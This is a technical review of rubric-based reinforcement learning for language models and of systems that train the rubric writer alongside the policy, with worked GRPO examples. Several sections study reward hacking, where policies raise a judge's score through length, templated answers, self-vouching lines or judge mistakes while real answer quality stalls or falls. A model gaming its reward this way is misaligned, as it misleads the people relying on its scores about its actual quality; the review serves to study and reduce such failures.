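# Training a language model and its grading rubric together

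## How a rubric becomes a training reward and why a fixed one stops helping

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or explaining a field of research. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and a training step makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, somebody writes the rubric before training begins and it stays the same throughout. During 2026, several papers described systems that also train the model that writes the rubric, usually in turns with the model that answers, so the rubric changes during training. This is called co-evolution.

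The policy is the model learning to answer prompts. A rubric generator writes a rubric for a prompt, and a judge (some papers say verifier or grader) uses the rubric to score an answer. The generator and judge together make up the evaluator. A reward model is an older kind of evaluator, trained to give an answer a single number without any written criteria. A fixed evaluator stays the same while the policy trains. The case against fixed evaluators is based largely on the arithmetic of the training step.

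### From a rubric to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method that most later work starts from. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, using the question and a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the dose formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the first correction is only partial, and fewer points for showing the steps and reading the base deficit correctly. A "pitfall" item with weight −1 covers answers that don't mention the danger of overcorrection.

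The judge, GPT-4o-mini in their runs, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Rubrics also need a rule for scoring faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively during training, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding one. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the largest positive total.

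Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat training on a judge's rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Using a single generic rubric for every prompt did worse than using rubrics specific to each prompt, because the generic one missed what each question required.

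Suppose the prompt is a question about how to treat a minor kitchen burn, and the rubric has four weighted criteria: advising the reader to cool the burn under running water (0.4), warning against ice (0.3), explaining when to see a doctor (0.2) and staying under 150 words (0.1). The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | water | 0.4 | −0.94 |
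| B | water, ice | 0.7 | +0.47 |
| C | water, ice, doctor | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| D | ice, length | 0.4 | −0.94 |

Answers A and D get the same score, although D leaves out the most important piece of advice. Once the verdicts are combined into one number, the rest of the procedure treats the two answers the same.

### From scores to an update

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

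$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four scores average 0.6. Their distances from the mean are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the squares of these sum to 0.18. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides this sum by the group size, here four, to get 0.045, and the square root of that is 0.212. Answer C therefore gets 0.3 / 0.212, or 1.41. Real groups are larger. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64.

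Every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) then inherits that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in B and C and lowers it for those in A and D. In full, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

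where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update.

The last term is the KL penalty. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of a model, usually the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference's, and it is zero when the two match. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts, and is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from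 Human Feedback*, write the same idea more compactly, as expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence. They include the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and a policy free to drift may exploit the flaws.

### When every answer passes

After several hundred training steps, all four of the policy's answers meet all four criteria of the burn rubric and score 1.0. Each score equals the mean, so all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why implementations such as *EvoRubrics* add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This loss of signal is called advantage collapse. It happens because the rubric is saturated, meaning that nearly all answers satisfy the criteria, so the criteria no longer separate them. The answers may still differ a good deal. For example, one might give bad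 advice about blisters, which no criterion covers.

Trouble starts a little before that point. If three answers score 1.0 and the fourth scores 0.9 because it runs to 160 words, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth answer had instead left out the running water and scored 0.6, its advantage would also have been −1.73. When the answers differ on only one criterion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that criterion's weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that GRPO favors questions whose scores vary little. When a rubric is near saturation, a trivial criterion or one erratic verdict from the judge can therefore affect the update as strongly as the most important criterion did at the start.

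Criteria saturate one at a time. *RARE* (2026) recorded when each of its starting criteria first gave full credit to all eight answers in a group, and the share that had done so rose faster late in training. That share can't fall even if some criteria later recover, so the acceleration is more informative than the rise itself.

A model may pass some criteria almost every time before training begins. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, ran the untrained model eight times on each of 90 tasks and graded the attempts against a fixed list of 21 criteria. The model failed "Protects secret values" in 81.8% of attempts and "Uses allowed tools only" in 2.8%. If failures were spread evenly across tasks, all eight attempts would pass the tool criterion on about 80% of tasks. *DRACO* drops criteria from the reward when nearly every attempt passes them.

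The advantages also vanish if all four burn answers miss every criterion and score 0. Ding and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric is too strict for a weak policy early in training and too easy for a strong one later. The evidence for the second claim is better. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) sorted groups of identically scored answers by their score, and in almost all of these groups every answer had met every criterion. This is expected when training raises the scores of a model that was already competent. Excessive strictness probably matters more for single criteria than for whole rubrics. On the same assumption of even spread, all eight *DRACO* attempts would fail the secrecy criterion in about a fifth of groups, and the criterion would contribute nothing in those groups.

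### When the score rises and the answers do not

A saturated rubric leaves the policy roughly where it is. Reward hacking does more damage, because the advantages stay large and reinforce the wrong thing. The term means raising the score without improving what the score stands for. Some writers set the bar higher: *RubricArmor* (2026) takes over a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which the true objective has to fall as the proxy rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. It splits the judge's score into three parts,

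$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias toward things like length, flattery or answers that vouch for themselves, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking is the case in which training builds up $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

GRPO computes advantages only from $J$. If answer B in the first table ended with the line "this also covers when to seek medical help", but said nothing else on the subject, a careless judge would give it the 0.2 for that criterion. B would then score 0.9, the same as C, which does tell the reader when to see a doctor, and both would get an advantage of +1.0. The added line would roughly double B's advantage and cut C's by almost a third.

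Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this with a fixed rubric in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps they graded the policy on a separate, harder set of medical prompts, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another company. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell further, by 21.5 points from its peak. The medical reward on the training prompts averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, so a policy can be hacking its reward even when that reward is nearly saturated.

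The stronger judge can be wrong, but a constant bias would shift its curve up or down, not make it fall while the other curve rises. Yang and colleagues concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce that pattern. They rely on a closer look at the answers, which had become more alike and more like templates.

They attribute the decline to the rubric staying fixed. A criterion that is rewarded the same way at every step gives the policy a fixed target, and many criteria recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" wherever it appears. To test this explanation, they removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. With about half the criteria removed, the science score still fell after its peak, by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The fixed rubric therefore seems to cause some of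 the decline, but not most of it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric from omissions in the rubric itself. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria that it newly credited the policy with meeting and calculated the share of those credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no trend. The most common mistake was passing an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

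Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel compared the trained model with the original using the rubric, it picked the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel picked the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but scored lower on correctness, relevance and especially conciseness, which fell by 2.91 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false.

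Making a rubric's criteria harder fixes saturation by spreading the scores out again. But if the new criteria only add more things to mention, they may well encourage the hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which calls for a different kind of criterion. They propose negative criteria and rubric updates during training as next steps, but tested neither.

### Earlier evaluators that moved

Researchers were changing the evaluator during training before they used rubrics. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and researchers fit a reward model to their choices. As the policy changes, its answers stop resembling the ones people compared. One remedy is to collect comparisons of the newer answers and fit the reward model again, which requires more human labor each round. The human standard behind the comparisons stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* described an automatic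 version for mathematics that retrained the reward model in rounds on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% older data. A fixed rule labeled each sample by whether its final answer was correct.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. After some fine-tuning on human examples, Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, with the best marked as better, and the model trained on those pairs for two rounds. Because the same weights did both tasks, every update to the policy also changed the judge. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, with no new grading examples. The judging prompt stayed the same throughout, giving one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and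 expertise, whatever the question. Answers more than doubled in length across the rounds, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking had played a part.

The self-rewarding method improved judging only as a by-product, but *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained it directly. The model graded each answer eleven times, then acted as a "meta-judge" that compared pairs of its own gradings and picked the more accurate one. These choices became training data for judging in the first two of four rounds; the last two trained only the answering. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the self-rewarding method in the same setup.

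The five-point scale stayed fixed, and here it saturated for two reasons. The policy's answers improved, so their grades rose toward 5. The judge also became more generous. Its average grade for answers from the original, untrained model, whose quality could not have improved, rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. By the second round, the meta-judge was favoring the grading with the higher score in 98% of cases. Training the evaluator therefore sped up the loss of signal, although it might be expected to prevent it.

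Gunjal and colleagues replaced the all-purpose scale with a separate rubric for each prompt. They fixed the rubrics before training and froze the judge's weights, so only the policy changed. But because rubrics are written out, the model that generates them and the judge that reads them can be trained separately. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator alongside the policy and keeps a small judge frozen.

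## An alternating loop step by step: EvoLM

In EvoLM, a single model, Qwen3-8B, writes either an answer or a rubric, depending on its instructions. The frozen judge is Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family. Training alternates between 50 steps of answering and 50 steps of rubric writing, which worked best of the five phase lengths that Li and colleagues tried. By step 1,000, each role has had 500 steps. The two roles share one set of weights, as in the self-rewarding method, so training one also changes the other.

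### What happens in each phase

A policy step starts with 64 prompts, and the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each. The rubric describes what earns full, partial or no credit on each criterion. The judge rates one answer at a time, from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and returns the weighted sum. GRPO turns the eight scores into advantages. If all eight scores are the same, the trainer discards the group and keeps sampling until it has 64 prompts whose answers differ in score. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't fix the saturated rubrics that produce identical scores.

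In a rubric step, the answers stay fixed while the rubrics vary. Each prompt comes with a preference pair, two answers with one marked as better. The model writes eight candidate rubrics from the prompt, without seeing the pair. The judge scores both answers under each rubric, and the difference between the two scores is that rubric's margin. GRPO makes the rubrics with above-average rewards more likely. Hiding the pair stops the model from writing criteria that fit only those two answers. It also matches the policy phase, where the model writes the rubric without seeing any answers.

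### From a hidden rubric to a reward

Li and colleagues derive the rubric reward by treating the rubric as a hidden variable. Someone observes that answer $y^+$ is better than answer $y^-$, but not the standard that makes it better. Let $m_R$ be the margin under rubric $R$, meaning the judge's score for $y^+$ minus its score for $y^-$. The derivation assumes that the probability of the observed preference depends only on this margin:

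$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,R)=\sigma(m_R),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at most 1 and the probability at most 0.73.

Many rubrics could explain the same preference. Averaging over all of them, each weighted by its prior probability $p(R\mid x)$, gives the overall probability of the preference:

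$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sum_R p(R\mid x)\,\sigma(m_R)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every rubric a model could write. Variational inference, a standard approach to hidden variables, replaces it with an average over samples from a second distribution. Here that distribution is the rubric generator, $q(R\mid x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(R\mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged but makes it an average over rubrics that the generator writes. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

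$$\log P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim q}\big[\log\sigma(m_R)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(R\mid x)\,\|\,p(R\mid x)\big)$$

Training the generator to increase the right-hand side increases a lower bound on the probability of the observed preference. The first term grows when the preferred response scores higher than the other under the generator's rubrics. The second is a KL penalty that discourages rubrics that were improbable to begin with.

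The reward that Li and colleagues actually use is simpler:

$$r(R)=0.7\,m_R+0.3\,f_R$$

$f_R$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 if not. A valid rubric is machine-readable, has at least two criteria with positive weights, and has weights that sum to within 0.15 of 1. Training needed this term, although the derivation doesn't include it. By step 1,000, only 67% of rubrics were valid with the margin alone, compared with 99% when $f_R$ was included.

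The plain margin also differs from the logarithm of the sigmoid, which flattens as the margin grows, with a slope of 0.73 at a margin of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.27 at 1. For the same increase in margin, the generator therefore improves the bound more by correcting a wrong ranking than by widening a margin that is already positive, while the linear reward rises equally in both cases. The reward also omits the bound's KL term. GRPO applies its own KL penalty instead, with a coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

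### Where the preference pairs come from

The derivation takes the preference as given, but EvoLM has no human or outside model to supply one. Li and colleagues describe three ways to make preference pairs from the policy's own output.

Temporal contrast pairs the current policy's answer with an answer to the same question from 20 to 100 policy steps earlier, and marks the newer one as better. The trainer keeps a buffer of 2,048 past answers for this purpose. Nobody checks the labels, which depend on the assumption that the policy has improved since the older answer.

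Another method has the model read an answer without its question and guess what the question was. The model then answers the guessed question, and this new answer serves as the worse answer to the original question. For example, if the policy answers a geometry problem with only "144", the model might guess "What is 12 squared?", and its answer to that question would not mention geometry. The guessing step resembles the method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), which scores an answer by how closely the guess matches the original instruction.

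The model can also answer the same question twice, once with a rubric in its instructions and once without. The answer written with the rubric counts as better. This is close to circular, because the current generator wrote that rubric. If the rubric required a haiku at the end, the pair of answers would reward later rubrics that also require haikus.

Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which pairs they used. Their method section says that EvoLM combines all three kinds by default. Their ablation table lists temporal contrast alone, which compares newer answers with older ones, as the main configuration, and the combination of all three as a variant that produced a weaker policy. The appendix says that the "current main run uses temporal contrast" and that the other two prompts are included because the ablations needed them. The abstract also mentions only temporal contrast. The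 main results therefore come from temporal contrast, and the method section probably describes an older setup.

### One prompt through a full cycle

One example question in EvoLM asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The correct answer is 144, from a square with sides of 12. The rubrics in this walk-through are modeled on real ones, but the answers and scores are invented.

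The cycle begins in a policy phase. The model writes a rubric with five criteria worth 0.2 each: using the perimeter formula, expressing the area in one variable, choosing a valid method, calculating the maximum correctly and explaining why the best shape is a square. It also writes eight answers. Four reach 144 with full working, and one gives 144 with almost no working. The other three choose an 8-by-16 rectangle and answer 128, with tidy algebra.

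A small judge can't reliably work out the maximum itself. It gives 0.9 to the four full answers, 0.7 to the terse one and 0.8 to the three wrong ones. The advantages are +0.90, −1.98 and −0.54 respectively, so the update pushes hardest against the terse answer, even though it is correct.

In the rubric phase, the same question comes up with a pair. The newer answer reaches 144 with full working, and the older one, from 40 policy steps earlier, says 128. The model writes eight rubrics, but four are enough to show the calculation:

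| Rubric | Newer answer | Older answer | Margin | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five general criteria | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| B: 0.8 for "the answer is 144", 0.2 for working | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | +1.64 |
| C: mostly neat presentation | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −1.06 |
| D: names 144, but the weights add up to 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Only B gets a positive advantage. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, an earlier version of the method, gave a reward of 1 if the judge ranked the pair correctly and 0 if not. Under that rule, A, B and D would all have scored 1, and the model would have learned to avoid C but not to prefer B to A.

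After 50 rubric steps on many prompts, the next policy phase begins. The model now writes a rubric like B for the rectangle question. Suppose it writes the same eight answers as before. The full answers score 1.0, the terse one 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2. The advantages become +0.87, +0.33 and −1.27, so the update now favors every correct answer over every wrong one.

The scores rank the responses better, and the wider gap between scores makes that ranking harder to reverse. Noise of 0.1 in the judge's scores can easily reverse a gap of 0.1 but not one of 0.6. The wider gap doesn't make the update larger, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

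B stops being useful for training the generator once the older answers also give 144. Both answers then get the 0.8, so the margin can't exceed the remaining 0.2. The highest reward now goes to a rubric that distinguishes the answers in some other way.

### How the rubrics changed

Li and colleagues tracked the rubrics on 100 prompts during training. They counted how many criteria were label-only, meaning 40 characters or fewer, like "Keyword Frequency", and how many named a specific value, such as a number, a formula or an exact string. They mainly compared the untrained model with EvoLM at step 1,000.

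| Rubrics | Criteria per rubric | Characters per criterion | Label-only | Naming a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 57 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, step 100 | 3.7 | 59 | 23.5% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, step 1,000 | 3.0 | 112 | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| EvoLM with other instructions, step 1,000 | 11.4 | 73 | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| Rerun in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, step 1,000 | 5.2 | 60 | 11.8% | 14.5% |

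Training made the rubrics more specific. One writing task asks for three paragraphs, each containing the word "innovation" at least twice. The untrained model's rubric has short labels such as "Structure and Formatting", and the judge has to infer what they require. The trained rubric states the number of paragraphs, the keyword, how often it must appear and which words are forbidden. For a question about blood clotting, early labels about "accuracy" and "depth" became sentences naming platelets, clotting factors and disorders such as hemophilia. For a question from someone who constantly feels dread, the trained rubric puts 0.6 of the weight on addressing the feeling and offering coping strategies, with examples such as grounding techniques.

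The margin reward gives the generator a reason to write this way. For a judge that follows the rubric, the margin is a sum over criteria:

$$m_R=\sum_k w_k\,\big(c_k(x,y^+)-c_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $c_k$ is the judge's rating on criterion $k$, now anywhere from 0 to 1. A criterion adds to the margin only if the judge rates the two answers differently. To apply "calculates the maximum correctly", the judge has to solve the problem. To apply "the answer is 144", it only has to read the answer. The weights have to add up to about 1, so any weight on a criterion that the judge can't apply is weight that could have earned margin elsewhere.

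This sum doesn't measure how much a criterion matters to the person asking. In the writing task, the trained rubric puts 0.8 of the weight on formatting and keywords and 0.2 on whether the text contains anything useful about its subject. Li and colleagues explain the low weight on content by noting that a small judge can check constraints more reliably, but the policy still trains on those weights.

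The instructions for writing rubrics may also explain the change. For questions with short, checkable answers, they call for a "dealbreaker" criterion stating that the answer is equivalent to a particular value, and they suggest a weight of 0.8. (They also say not to assume any specific answer, which seems inconsistent with this.) By step 100 the rectangle rubric already had a criterion worth 0.8 that named 144, and its weight was the same at step 1,000. Qwen3-8B would rarely get such an easy problem wrong, so both answers in most pairs probably had 144. The criterion would then have added little to the margin, so the instructions explain its weight better than the reward does.

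A run with different instructions supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues asked for five to ten criteria and left out the dealbreaker. The share of criteria naming a value rose from 5.1% at step 100 to 7.3% at step 1,000, with a high of 10.5% in between. This run probably also used the all-or-nothing reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. But the earlier version of EvoLM used that reward too, and its trained rubrics still encoded solutions as checkable criteria, so the margin evidently isn't necessary for that.

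Longer criteria are better evidence that the reward had an effect, because the trained rubrics increasingly broke the instruction to cover one aspect per criterion. In the writing task, a single criterion covered the number of paragraphs, their titles and the separators between them. Combining aspects may increase the margin reward, but in the policy phase it lets an answer pass more easily while meeting only part of a criterion, the mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues saw most often.

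The counts are also imprecise. "Provides the correct maximum area (144)" is 39 characters long, so it counts as label-only even though it names the answer. A criterion that only repeats a number from the prompt can count as naming a value. The untrained model's rubric for the rectangle question has five equal weights and no dealbreaker, so that model probably had different instructions from the trained one. The comparison with step 100 is fairer and gives nearly the same figures.

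The rerun in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* found much less change. It used the same models and alternation, but its label-only share was 9% at step 200, 4% at step 400 and 12% at step 1,000. Only 82% of its final rubrics were valid, and the one for the rectangle question required "the correct maximum-area value" without giving it. Its rubrics averaged 5.2 criteria, although EvoLM's main instructions allow at most five, so the rerun probably used different instructions. Either way, alternating the two phases does not by itself produce the rubrics that Li and colleagues describe.

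### When the expected value is wrong

A criterion that names a value is useful only if the value is right. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer can take the value from its reference answer, but EvoLM's generator is given only the question and has to solve it to find the value. The number of criteria that name a value does not measure how often the generator gets the value right.

Suppose the model writes the criterion "the answer is 128" for the rectangle question, again with a weight of 0.8. The three wrong answers from the invented example now score 1.0 and get an advantage of +1.28. The four full correct answers score 0.2 and get −0.67, while the terse correct one scores 0 and gets −1.15. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes false positives, which are wrong solutions that earn a reward, from false negatives, which are correct solutions that earn none. The wrong value in this criterion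 produces both, whereas with a vague criterion the judge could still recognize a correct answer.

The rubric phase corrects the mistake only if the pair of answers exposes it. If the newer answer says 144 and the older one says 128, the wrong rubric has a margin of −0.8 and a reward of −0.26, and training makes it less likely. If the newer answer says 128 and the older one says 144, the same rubric gets a reward of 0.86. If both answers give the same number, the value in the rubric adds nothing to the margin, whether it is right or wrong. The reward therefore depends on whether the value agrees with the newer answer. Because the same weights produce the rubric and the newer answer, a mistake that the model makes consistently will tend to appear in both.

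The judge could in principle recognize a wrong value and ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked thirteen models to grade answers strictly against the reference. The judges often overrode the replacement when it was an unrelated name or term. On one set of questions, Qwen3-30B gave the verdict the reference called for only 70% of the time with these replacements, compared with 90% when the wrong reference was plausible. When the wrong reference matched the answer the judge itself would have given, the judges followed it almost as reliably as a correct one.

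This pattern is unfortunate for EvoLM because the judge is most likely to catch absurd values, while a capable generator's mistakes are mostly plausible ones like 128. The generator and judge also come from the same model family and may well make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues studied reference answers, not rubric criteria, and the smallest Qwen3 model they tested had 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

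How much harm wrong values do depends on how common they are, and the model's own accuracy gives a rough idea of that. The policy trained with EvoLM gets about 96% on GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems, but only 54% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On questions as hard as GPQA's, a value the model worked out for itself could be wrong nearly half the time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained on noisy answer labels, including in a test with 50% noise, fell clearly behind models trained on correct ones. On competition math, the models with noisy labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five refinements of GRPO did no better than the ordinary version on the same noisy labels. EvoLM's rubrics also give some credit for the working shown, which may soften the effect, but the expected value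 has a weight of 0.8 and so decides most of the score.

A value can also be correct but incomplete, because some questions have several right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's reference answers but right according to human annotators. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Across 624 answers, grading by the references alone wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. An EvoLM rubric that names one acceptable answer would probably err in the same direction, penalizing good answers that the generator left out.

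## Which parts are trained and which stay fixed

EvoLM trains the policy and the rubric generator, freezes the judge, and writes new rubric text for every prompt. Other systems train and freeze different parts. Model weights and rubric text can change independently. A frozen model will write a different rubric at every step if it is given new answers. In the self-rewarding method, the judge's weights kept changing while its five-point scale stayed the same.

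The choice of which parts to train affects how much computing a run needs and how much of the evaluator a person can read. It also determines whether the result depends on a commercial model, a set of human rankings or scores that the policy gives itself.

### An outside model rewrites the rubric

The simplest way to update a rubric during training is to train only the policy and have another model revise the criteria. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) did this for deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The policy started as Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

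Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write a starting set of criteria for each question, and these apply throughout training. At every step, it reads the question, all of the policy's answers, the searches behind them and the criteria already in use. Its instructions are to group the answers by quality, find what separates the better ones from the worse, and write up to five criteria that cover what the existing ones miss. Some of these reward a strength, while others penalize a fault, such as copying passages word for word from sources to raise the citation score. If the existing criteria are enough, GPT-4.1 adds none.

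New criteria count toward the reward immediately. Afterwards, the trainer calculates the standard deviation of each added criterion's scores across the group of answers. It deletes criteria where this is zero and keeps those with the highest values, up to a fixed number. This cap limits the number of judge calls, because the judge grades one criterion per call. For a group of eight answers, five extra criteria mean 40 extra calls.

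This ranking favors criteria that split the group evenly. A criterion that four of eight answers pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that seven of eight pass has 0.33. A criterion about headings could therefore displace one that catches a single dangerous answer. The trainer also deletes added criteria that every answer fails, although these may describe what the policy has yet to learn.

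Shao and colleagues illustrate the value of reading the answers with a small test on one prompt, a request for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before answering). The only starting criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the method. Some answers contained Python code, a known tendency of Qwen models that few people would think to forbid in advance. Given these answers, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria penalizing the code, and code became rarer than in a run with only the starting criterion. Because the test used a single prompt and a deliberately thin rubric, it doesn't show how large the benefit is. In the full task, training without the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

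To test whether the policy was simply learning from a stronger commercial model, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, as both rubric writer and judge. After 1,000 steps, the average gain across four benchmarks was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. The Qwen rubric writer also had less information, because it saw only the final answers and not the searches. Most of the rubric writer's advantage therefore seems to come from being able to compare all the answers side by side, which the policy can't do while writing one of them.

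Adding criteria to a rubric dilutes the existing ones. If a rubric with four equally weighted criteria gains five more of the same weight, the original four drop from 100% of the score to 44%. *RARE* avoids this by replacing criteria one for one. In its main task, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes eight video scripts for a request, and a frozen judge gives each script a whole-number score on every criterion. A criterion can be replaced only when all eight scripts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements with the same maximum scores as the criteria they replace. The reward still runs from 0 to 1, and each remaining criterion keeps its share of it.

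The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy update. Because the old criterion gave all eight the same score, removing it doesn't affect their order, so any change in order comes from the replacement. In one case, all eight scripts included the requested elements, and the replacement criterion was whether the events explained one another. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

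Replacements made the scores differ again in 78.2% of 3,336 revisions. Those that targeted a flaw in the current scripts worked best, beating fixed rubrics by 3.82 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.98 for replacements that described a desirable quality. This result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' proposal to use negative criteria as a remedy for rubrics that mostly reward adding things. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain. But human raters also preferred the flaw-based version in 38 of 60 pairs, and the fixed-rubric version in only 13.

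The policy no longer gets any reward for meeting a replaced criterion, so it could stop meeting it. At the end of training, 90.4% of newly written scripts still got full marks on the dropped criteria, which all eight scripts had once met. The permanent starting criteria in DR Tulu protect against this forgetting. *RARE* also tested an adaptation of DR Tulu's method on the script task, where it scored 1.6 points below fixed rubrics. That adaptation had no web search, so it lacked much of the information that helped the original.

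Revising the rubrics in *RARE* added 7.8% to the number of model calls during training, and half of the extra calls went to GPT-5.4. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs more computing because its policy answers each prompt both with and without seeing the rubric. If every answer in both groups passes a criterion, a rewriting model makes it stricter. If every answer fails, the rewriting model loosens the criterion but keeps its purpose and weight. *RARE* leaves failed criteria unchanged. Loosening gives a weak policy something to learn from, but it seems risky for safety rules. If an agent exposes a secret in every attempt, loosening the criterion to penalize only clear violations makes it a worse rule, even if it separates the attempts better.

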